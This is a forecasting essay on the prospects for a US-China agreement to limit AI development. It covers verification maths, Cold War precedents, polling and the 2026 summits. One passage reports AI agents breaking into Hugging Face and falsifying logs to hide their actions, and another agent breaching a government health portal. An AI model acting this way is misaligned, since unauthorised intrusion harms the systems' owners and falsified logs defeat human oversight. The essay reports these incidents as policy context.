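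Some participants think this danger is small, because most useful algorithms work only at large scale. Even so, Astral Codex Ten accepts that a deal between countries that don't trust each other becomes impossible once ordinary academic computers can train dangerous AI. Verification can give countries more time, but how much depends on research that nobody can predict well.

### How much detection would a wary leader need?

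Suppose inspectors and spies together have a 30% chance each year of discovering a covert project. That could come from three independent sources with yearly chances of 10%, 10% and 15%. If the project takes three years, the chance of catching it before it finishes is

1 − (1 − 0.3)^3 = 0.66

or about 66%. If the other country needs a year to respond, it has to discover the project within two years, and the chance falls to 51%.

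Treating the years as independent may be too hopeful. Suppose half of all covert projects are careless, with a 60% chance of discovery each year, and the other half are impossible to find. The average chance of discovery in the first year is still 30%, but the chance of catching a project within three years is only 47%.

Whether 66% is enough depends on how likely the rival is to cheat. In the model from the previous section, a leader with a 0.7 chance of winning and a 20% risk of catastrophe values a race at 0.56 and a deal at 0.594. The deal is better by only 0.034. Suppose that a cheat whom nobody catches in time always wins, leaving the leader with 0, and that catching one restarts the race on the old terms. If *a* is the chance that the rival cheats and *m* is the chance of missing it, the leader should accept the deal when

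0.034 × (1 − *a*) > 0.56 × *a* × *m*

With a 66% chance of catching a cheat, *m* is 0.34, and the leader should accept the deal only if it thinks the rival is less than about 15% likely to cheat. The next table shows the yearly detection rate a more suspicious leader would need.

| Time a covert project needs | If the rival has a 20% chance of cheating | If the rival has a 50% chance of cheating |
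|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 94% | 99.6% |
| 1 year | 76% | 94% |
| 3 years | 38% | 61% |
| 5 years | 25% | 43% |
| 10 years | 13% | 24% |

How long breakout takes matters as much as how good the inspections are. A 30% yearly chance of detection would satisfy the less suspicious leader if a covert project needed at least four years, and the more suspicious one if it needed at least eight. If Plan A is right that cheating would take more than a decade, fairly ordinary spying might be enough. If a project could succeed in six months, as it might with enough hidden chips during an intelligence explosion, almost no realistic verification system would be enough. One participant in the *AI 2040* discussion thought that espionage had a better than 70% chance of finding a covert project, but that was a guess about a world that had already dismantled its chip industry.

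A covert project that is unlikely to win can be worth less than keeping the deal. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that China would gain from signing Plan A and cheating whatever happened, because the deal would slow the United States, but China would get that benefit by complying too. Suppose a covert project has a 10% chance of winning and a 66% chance of getting caught, and otherwise the deal continues. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, cheating is worth about 0.38 to the laggard, compared with 0.594 for keeping the deal. If the laggard had caught up by the time its rival discovered the project, cheating would still be worth only 0.49.

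The leader would be more tempted to cheat at the same odds. Cheating is worth 0.592 to it, almost exactly as much as complying, because getting caught only returns it to a race it expects to win. China might therefore have more reason than the United States to insist on strict inspections, and both would need to face a punishment harsher than a return to the race. Plan A's threat to destroy new data centres is meant to provide one.

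False alarms could also cause trouble, because data centres have faults and accounting errors that might look like cheating. Coe and Vaynman's model leaves this problem out. It assumes that monitoring sometimes misses cheating but never detects cheating where there is none. If inspectors monitored 500 clusters and 1% had an unexplained discrepancy each year, countries would have five possible violations a year to argue about. More sensitive checks would catch more cheating but also produce more of these disputes.

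Good verification won't make either side want a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must be open to an agreement in principle before the means of enforcing it matter, and in its view they are not. If Washington and Beijing did want to limit large data centres, problems with verification probably wouldn't prevent a deal, at least while frontier AI still needed huge numbers of chips. Such problems could easily prevent a deal to limit algorithms or robots.

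If both governments became frightened before the new devices were ready, they could start by temporarily shutting down large data centres. This would be much easier to check than a ban on certain kinds of training, because a site uses far less electricity when its chips are switched off. But a shutdown would also cut off all of the data centres' customers, so neither government could keep it up for long without better tools.

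## What could change leaders' minds in time?

Leaders sometimes accept agreements after a frightening crisis that they had refused before it. The best-known case is the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. The United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw them. American officials had needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode his first settlement offer, and in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. In July, American, Soviet and British negotiators in Moscow took less than two weeks to finish a treaty banning all nuclear tests except underground ones. It took effect in October, less than a year after the crisis.

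The crisis sped up a deal that governments had already partly negotiated. They had discussed a test ban since 1955 but had got stuck on inspections, because Washington wanted about seven a year at Soviet sites and Moscow would allow no more than three. They resolved this by leaving underground tests out of the ban, since each side could detect the other kinds with its own instruments.

The fright of the Cuban missile crisis also pushed the Soviet Union to build more missiles. Khrushchev had backed down partly because the United States had far more long-range missiles, and his successors caught up before agreeing to limits in 1972.

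Other alarming events have usually led to less.

| Year | Event | What rivals agreed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Nothing; the Baruch Plan failed |
| 1962 | Cuban Missile Crisis | Hotline and partial test ban within a year |
| 1983 | War scare during the NATO exercise Able Archer | Better hotline in 1984; no limit on missiles until 1987 |
| 1986 | Explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant | Treaty on warning other countries of nuclear accidents, within six months |
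| 2001 | Anthrax letters in the United States | Nothing |
| 2001–02 | Military standoff between India and Pakistan | Hotline and advance notice of missile tests by 2005 |
| 2007 | China destroys a satellite with a missile | No limit on such weapons |

Only one of these seven cases was followed by a limit within a year. Hotlines and warning systems were more common. The cases are hand-picked, so they can't give a reliable rate.

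The 2001 anthrax attacks show that a shock can do little to change a government's mind when it dislikes the deal on offer. In July 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because inspectors might learn the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. That autumn, letters containing anthrax killed five people, but in December the United States still tried to end the negotiations.

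### The warnings of 2026

The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos models was an early warning. On 9 July, Axios wrote that the Trump administration had only just come around to the idea of AI safety. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face a few days later, so that attack can't explain the change, but Mythos is a likely cause.

But one official response to this kind of ability was to keep it from foreigners. The brief export controls on Claude Fable 5, a sister model of Mythos 5, restricted who could use it but did nothing to slow work on the next model. Similarly, in 1946 the US Congress banned sharing nuclear secrets, even with Britain, which had helped build the atomic bomb. A government that fears a technology may try to keep it to itself before it considers limiting it.

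The Hugging Face attack was alarming because nobody had ordered it. According to VOA, an American government broadcaster, nearly 700 agents broke in and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal.

The attack probably influenced the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to create in late September. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent getting into websites without permission, which is close to what happened in July. The two governments might have agreed to a channel anyway. Like the treaty after Chernobyl, it would not set any limits.

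Washington's main domestic response was also modest. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that calls for internal and external reviews (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). Members of both parties had proposed laws, but Pointer reported in October that none was likely to advance soon. President Trump continued to oppose a slowdown and had called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

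OpenAI gave up more than either government. It cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns and postponed its plans to sell shares to the public. But these decisions put no limit on anyone else.

A worse incident might change more, but much would depend on whom governments blamed. A Brookings Institution researcher gave VOA the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American system did this to a Chinese hospital, Beijing might see a shared danger, or it might think the United States had attacked on purpose and was lying about it. The second reaction would probably speed up the race.

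### Companies and their money

Some of the people who build AI now want to slow it down. In 2024 Dario Amodei called for democracies to use AI for military superiority. On 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

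Other executives responded within days. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Musk, who owns xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". But Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

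Employees have pressed their companies too, including through a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Companies that ignore their objections risk losing skilled researchers, who can easily find work elsewhere. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to a political network that opposes strict AI rules. He backed out of giving it another $25 million after a backlash from his staff, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

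This support matters because a president who wanted a limit would otherwise have to fight the whole industry. But allowing an evaluator into the office is a much smaller concession than accepting a cap on compute, and a company that calls for everyone to slow down gives up nothing until the others agree. The companies also have a lot to lose from a cap on chips, which could leave some of their new data centres half empty. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest a total of $725 billion in 2026, much of it in data centres (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*).

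So far the industry has spent very little of its money on politics. The two main AI funding networks, one for stricter rules and one against them, together spent about $117 million on the midterm elections. The four companies planned to invest that much every hour and a half. If a binding limit looked likely, its opponents could afford a far bigger campaign.

### What American voters want

Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before the summer's attacks. In February, 63% said so in a Pew Research Center survey (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In late September, 64% said so in a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (summarised in Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The two polls aren't strictly comparable, because 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure and almost none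 of AP-NORC's were. Still, if the attacks had frightened the public badly, the second figure should have been clearly higher.

The AP-NORC poll found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held this view. But a September CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it, which is closer to Plan A than to MIRI's near-total halt.

Trump's main reason for resisting a slowdown is that China might gain an advantage (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Many voters care less about this. In June, 43% of Americans said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats (Pew Research Center, *What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). When a Fox News poll made voters choose, eight in ten preferred careful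 development and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025). A majority chose stricter rules over keeping the American lead in another poll (Change Research, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).

Pew also found that 36% of Americans think China is ahead in developing AI, while 12% think the United States is. A country that expects to lose a race has more reason to want a deal, so American voters may be more open to one than American officials, who mostly believe their country is winning.

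That readiness might not survive a campaign against a particular agreement. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, a political group, 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep a deal limiting AI. The share who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible rose to 33% after people considered the threat of Chinese leadership. Americans can still support some treaties despite this distrust. In a University of Maryland survey, 74% favoured an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons with an agency to enforce it. But unlike that ban, a limit on growth could leave most voters poorer than they would otherwise be.

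### The November midterms

Republicans lost heavily in the midterms on 3 November. The president's party usually loses seats in them, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. The result was therefore not a vote on AI, but AI was unpopular. Two thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll reported by NDTV Profit said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres.

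| Network | Aim | Spent | Candidates for Congress elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Stricter AI rules | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled |

The last column makes Leading the Future look more successful than it was, because the group backed many candidates in safe seats. It won the most prominent contest between the two networks, a Democratic primary in New York in June. It spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and he lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. In November, Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost a seat that her party normally wins easily.

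The new House will include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado. They will find it hard to pass a federal one, because a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster and the president can veto it. A treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators who vote, or 67 if all of them do.

A president can avoid the treaty vote by making an executive agreement, though he might still need Congress to give him the power to bind American companies. His opinion therefore matters more than a few dozen seats in the House. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI in September, but voters have limited influence over his opinion because he can't run for president again.

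### What is known about China

More than 85% of Chinese respondents in an international survey thought AI did more good than harm, compared with fewer than 45% of Americans. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* warns against reading this as simple enthusiasm. More than 24 million Chinese workers had lost jobs in state industry by the end of 1999, and the experience taught people to join every new trend in case it was their last chance. Someone who feels that AI is inevitable may call it beneficial and still fear it, so the survey questions can't separate enthusiasm from a sense of inevitability.

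Other surveys are older and narrower. In *Survey*, a study of students at elite Chinese universities, 60.7% thought that AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated. Support for a pause seems to have been weaker in China than in America. *Survey* cites a Chinese poll in which 27.4% supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, while an American poll found 51% in favour of a pause.

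Since China's leaders don't face competitive elections, the views of scientists with access to them may matter more than public opinion. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects warnings from some of these scientists, including one that AI could eventually cause human extinction. But Chinese schools and officials have long taught that a country that falls behind gets beaten. Leaders who believe this would find it hard to accept a limit that left China permanently second.

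### How much time is left?

Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, which leaves two years from January 2027. The past limits that took effect needed a median of seven years, so on this timeline an ordinary negotiation would probably finish too late to prevent an intelligence explosion.

Other forecasters expect much more time. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports when forecasters expect artificial general intelligence if it arrives this century. The median date is 2050 among AI experts and 2047 among people with outstanding forecasting records. The institute's test is harder than Kokotajlo's because the AI must outperform nine in ten professionals at every mainly non-physical job. The institute has also said that its median expert seems to be underestimating progress. But even if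 automated research arrived in 2040, a negotiation as slow as any behind the past limits would have time to finish.

Governments can move faster than the median when they have already done most of the preparation. The final talks on the test ban took less than two weeks because diplomats had spent years on the details. For AI, there are draft terms but no joint text, and the verification devices are still in small pilots. Officials could use the next two years to prepare the text and the devices without first deciding whether they want a deal.

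Kokotajlo suggested a quicker model in his interview with Rodriguez and Cox. He expects Plan A to resemble the wartime cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union more than a treaty that two governments sign and then carry out, and he expects it to involve hundreds of officials in constant contact. The Soviet Union had been almost an enemy until Germany invaded it in June 1941, and it kept spying on the American bomb project even as an ally. This is good evidence that countries can cooperate quickly despite deep distrust. But the allies were fighting a common enemy and wanted each other's armies to be stronger, while under Plan A each government would be asking the other to hold back.

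Short timelines make the danger more urgent but leave fewer years to reach a deal. At the historical success rate of 5.4% a year, an open proposal has a 39% chance of succeeding within nine years. To have the same chance within two years, it would need a rate of about 22% a year, four times as high. Fear might raise the rate that much. The test ban had been under discussion for seven years when the Cuban missile crisis broke out, and it was in force within a year of it. But that is only one case, and people remember it because it succeeded.

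Urgency could also make a deal less attractive, because a government close to automating its research might think it was about to win. And if governments failed to stop an intelligence explosion once research was automated, they could still limit an industrial explosion, provided that neither country had already gained control of the other. They would have time because factories and robots take years to build. So it isn't clear whether expecting automation sooner should raise or lower a forecaster's probability of an agreement.

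### A change of leader

New leaders have sometimes made deals possible. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on medium-range missiles in November 1983. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and he and Ronald Reagan signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. A new leader can also end a deal, as Trump did in 2018 when he withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement his predecessor made.

Trump's term ends in January 2029. On Kokotajlo's timeline, he would still be president when research was automated, so a forecast would depend on whether he changed his mind. On a longer timeline, his successors matter more. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator and possible candidate for 2028, used his victory speech in November to attack "tech titans" for building bunkers while warning of extinction. Attacking the companies is very different from proposing a deal with China, but the speech suggests that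 AI could be an issue in the next presidential election.

A forecaster can include this by estimating the chance of a deal under each kind of leader and weighting it by how likely that leader is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance is 1% under Trump. There is an even chance that the next president wants a limit, which would raise the yearly chance to 6%. Otherwise it stays at 1%, and the policy lasts until the end of 2035. The chance of a deal between 2027 and 2035 is then

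1 − 0.99^2 × (0.5 × 0.94^7 + 0.5 × 0.99^7)

or about 23%. If the opportunity closed at the end of 2028, it would be only 2%, because the next president would arrive too late.

China's leadership is harder to predict. Xi Jinping has no term limit, and the Communist Party congress due in 2027 will probably show whether he intends to stay. He would be 82 by the end of 2035, so a forecast to that date should allow for his death or retirement. A successor might be more willing to agree to limits, but might also spend the first year or two securing power at home. Three Soviet leaders died between November 1982 and March 1985, and the superpowers agreed to no new limits on their nuclear weapons in that time.

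## What have the United States and China agreed so far?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks about AI and set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. According to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, they had also agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions. But neither government had agreed to cap, slow or pause anything. They had reached no higher than rung 3 on the ladder of outcomes, where only rungs 5 and above limit growth.

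| Date | Result | Announced by | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Talks in Geneva | Both governments | 1 |
| November 2024 | People, not AI, decide whether to use nuclear weapons | Both governments, in writing | 3 |
| May 2026 | Plan for a formal AI dialogue | China's foreign ministry | 1 |
| September 2026 | Regular AI dialogue | Both governments, in writing | 1 |
| September 2026 | Channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in writing | 2, once it works |
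| November 2026 | People take part in major military decisions | Bessent, in an interview | 3, if China confirms it |
| November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" | President Trump, in an interview | None |

The Geneva talks were the first between the two governments on AI. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of the technology, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and they issued no joint statement. Six months later, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise required them to give up little, since neither had announced any plan to let a machine make that decision.

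### Beijing and Washington

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that Trump and Xi had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and that their governments would start a formal dialogue, South China Morning Post (2026) reported. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) opens with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". China used much the same phrase, but Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two official accounts and found that they meant different things by it. Washington presented the summit as a set of practical deals, while Beijing presented it as a new doctrine for the relationship. She called this "a mutually useful ambiguity". Such ambiguity would not help in a deal to limit growth, which needs a number that both sides interpret in the same way.

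The dialogue began in September as part of the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments published the results.

| | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | China-US AI Dialogue | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
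| Subject | Risks and benefits of AI | Risks and benefits of SI |
| Next round | In November | By November |
| Channel | For AI incidents | For SI incidents |

The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to replace the term "AI" with "super intelligence", which Trump prefers, but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, uses "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless so far, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for ordinary AI too. It could matter in a treaty, because a limit on "super intelligence" might apply to every chatbot or only to systems far more capable than any that now exist, and each government could choose the meaning that suited it.

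Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also noted that neither side had made clear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel or what a warning would contain. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. He said the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and probably hire technical staff to run the channel. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would answer at each end.

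The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This could help if an AI system did something that looked like an attack, but it too is a way of managing accidents and doesn't limit how fast either country can build.

### Shenzhen

American officials did not expect much from the next summit. According to IANS, an Indian news agency, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 10 November that the two sides had held technical conversations about AI safeguards but had nothing to announce. Bessent was more hopeful. *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, a news report from the same week, quotes him as expecting to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. That would be a step towards rung 4, although two governments can compare their tests without agreeing to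 use the same ones.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he presented this as one of the main results of Trump's trip.

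No written statement issued after the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". That could refer to weapons, but equally to chatbots or power stations. The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Xi may have made the promise in private, or Bessent may have read a great deal into a general remark.

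If Xi did make the promise, it covers far more than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has defined a "major" operation or explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation. If approving the operation were enough, an officer could give one order in the morning and let AI choose every target for the rest of the day. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommended.

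The evidence for "minimum guardrails" is even thinner. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) traces the phrase to an NBC interview with Trump. By this second-hand account, Trump said "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails" and added that he and Xi had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) also reports Trump as saying that both leaders thought guardrails were good, which supports the gist but not the exact words. The two presidents like the idea of guardrails but haven't agreed to build any, so a forecaster should give the phrase almost no weight.

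The governments scheduled another round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. It is unclear whether the meeting took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

### Does either government want to slow down?

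In his speech at APEC, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, and Interfax-Ukraine reported that he promised not to let that happen. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

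Trump has also said that he and Xi both want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. This is compatible with his statement at APEC if he accepts national rules but rejects international ones. That would still leave limited room for a deal, because two national limits can count as an agreement if each government makes its own conditional on the other's. But a cap on compute would "control" AI whether Congress or a treaty imposed it, so his words at APEC seem to rule out either kind of cap.

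Other American politicians disagree with him. In late November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She does not speak for the government, and her party does not control the White House.

Xi's public position is less clear. He wants the two countries to work together on AI risks and keep the technology under human control, but a government could do both and still build AI as fast as possible. He may believe that control requires a slower pace, but his remarks in Shenzhen don't show that he does.

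Suspicion of American motives would make it hard for China to accept an American proposal to slow down. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was getting ahead. They also expected the United States to tighten its controls on Chinese AI. A Chinese leader who believed them would probably see a joint cap as another attempt to hold China back.

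### Chip controls

The United States already restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres abroad. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to restrict such rentals and increase scrutiny of chip exports to several other countries. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, but the Chinese account of the summit did not mention chips.

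The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to Mint, so Bessent's department was tightening the controls while he led the talks. He told CNBC that American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the agreement on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition".

American export controls limit AI growth, but only in China, which has not agreed to them. They make a mutual limit less likely if they make the United States more confident of winning a race. They could make one more likely if the United States uses them to bargain, because China might accept a cap in return for access to American chips.

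That bargaining power may not last. The best American chip that China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of them because China was building its own industry. He thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". If they catch up, the United States will have less to offer, and inspectors will have a harder job because the sales records of Nvidia and TSMC will no longer cover most of China's chips.

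The controls might make it easier to verify a limit on compute. To stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips, data centre owners have to know who their customers are, and inspectors checking a limit would need some of the same information. But China would be unlikely to trust records that American officials had collected to enforce sanctions against it.

### Russia

Russia is not part of the AI dialogue, but it joined the United States and China for talks on nuclear weapons. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, they held a summit with Vladimir Putin, the first between all three countries. The three leaders declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it. Putin told reporters that the declaration had no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it.

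Trump, Xi and Putin did not announce any negotiations on limiting nuclear weapons, although Trump has wanted a three-way treaty since his first term. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). China says the other two must make large cuts before it accepts a limit. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Xi instead proposed regular high-level meetings and a three-way system for communicating in a crisis.

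China might make the same demand about AI. A cap that froze each country's stock of chips would leave China behind, just as a freeze on warheads would. It would then want either deep American cuts or room to catch up, which Plan A would give it. Beijing has been willing to discuss crisis communication while refusing limits on warheads, so the AI channel is only weak evidence that it would accept limits on AI.

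### First steps, or a substitute for limits?

Some observers think the talks could lead to broader cooperation. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, called the long-term prospects for AI cooperation "promising" after the May summit and credited the leaders with putting the subject in a more practical framework. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

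To run the incident channel, both governments would need reports from their AI companies, a shared definition of a serious incident, and officials who could discuss technical details with their counterparts. A limit on growth would need all of these too. If the reports then showed that accidents were becoming more frequent and more dangerous, the officials could use the existing channel to discuss a cap.

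The Cold War offers some support for the idea that agreements on incidents can lead to limits. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other about nuclear accidents, and eight months later they signed their first limits on long-range missiles. But they had been negotiating those limits since 1969, and the accident agreement came out of the same talks. The United States and China are not negotiating limits alongside their incident channel. India and Pakistan may be a closer comparison, since two decades after their hotline deal they still have no limit on their nuclear arsenals.

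Sceptics think the talks let both leaders look responsible while they carry on racing. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. After the May summit, the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) likewise predicted that future meetings would manage tensions without resolving the main conflicts.

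Trump's reasons for talking also support this view. Kyle Chan, another Brookings researcher, said that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve AI discussions, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times. Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Trump's confidence could also keep the talks from leading to limits, because a leader who expects to win has less reason to accept them.

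A successful channel might make limits less attractive by making the race safer. Suppose the leader in the earlier model has a 0.7 chance of winning and believes that a race carries an 18% risk of catastrophe. Racing is worth 0.7 × 0.82, or 0.574, so the leader prefers the deal, which is worth 0.594. If better communication cut the risk to 12%, racing would be worth 0.616 and the leader would race. The real effect would probably be smaller, because a hotline can help prevent an accidental war but can't stop a company from losing control of its own AI.

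The talks may have very little effect on the chance of a limit either way. Calling them a substitute for a limit implies that the two governments would be moving towards one without them, which seems doubtful given that Trump opposes anything that would "control or stifle" AI.

Events in 2027 should help to distinguish between these possibilities. The table starts from a 20% chance that the talks are leading towards a limit and shows how much different developments by the end of that year should change that figure. All the percentages, including the 20%, are invented.

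| Development by the end of 2027 | Chance if the talks are leading to a limit | Chance if they are not | New probability that they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one more round of talks | 95% | 85% | 22% |
| Incident channel in use | 80% | 60% | 25% |
| Both countries require companies to report incidents | 60% | 30% | 33% |
| US offers to relax chip controls in return for a limit | 20% | 4% | 56% |
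| Joint tests of devices for monitoring data centres | 40% | 5% | 67% |
| Either government proposes a numerical cap | 30% | 3% | 71% |

For the joint tests, the calculation is

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.67

or 67%. More meetings and a working hotline barely change the forecast, because the two governments would probably want them anyway. Joint tests would be much better evidence, since monitoring each other's data centres has little purpose without a limit to check. If there were no such tests by the end of 2027, the 20% would fall only to about 14%, because governments that were serious about a limit might simply need longer.

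A dispute over another issue could also test how much the two governments value the AI talks. In July 2024 China suspended its nuclear arms control talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan. The AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. So far the dialogue has continued despite the new chip controls. That may show that both sides value the talks, or only that continuing them requires little of them. If one government gave up something valuable to keep the talks going, such as a planned chip restriction or some secrecy about its data centres, that would be stronger evidence that it values them.

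## What probabilities have forecasters given?

Plan A puts the chance of its plan, or something like it, at 5–20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, raised his own estimate from 15% to 18% in the summer of 2026, according to a Lawfare podcast. In November, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that a "grand bargain" or arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

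Chan and Kokotajlo were talking about different events, so their estimates can't be compared directly, even though Chan sounds much more pessimistic. Neither gave a date by which the event had to happen. The table places these and other estimates on the ladder of outcomes, where rungs 5 to 7 are limits on growth.

| Forecaster and date | Event | Estimate | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A's authors, July 2026 | Plan A or something like it | 5–20% | 6 |
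| Plan A's authors, according to Friedman, July 2026 | Plan A | 3–15% | 6 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Plan A | 18% | 6 |
| Kokotajlo, July 2026 | Any major deal with China | "Seems unlikely" | Probably 5 or above |
| Chan, November 2026 | Grand bargain or arms control treaty | "Very, very unlikely" | Probably 5 or above |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | The MIRI draft treaty | Not "tomorrow" | 6 |

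None of these estimates gives the probability that any agreed limit will take effect between 2027 and 2035, which is the question set out earlier. The last one is hardly a forecast, since it rules out only immediate adoption.

### The numbers from Plan A's authors

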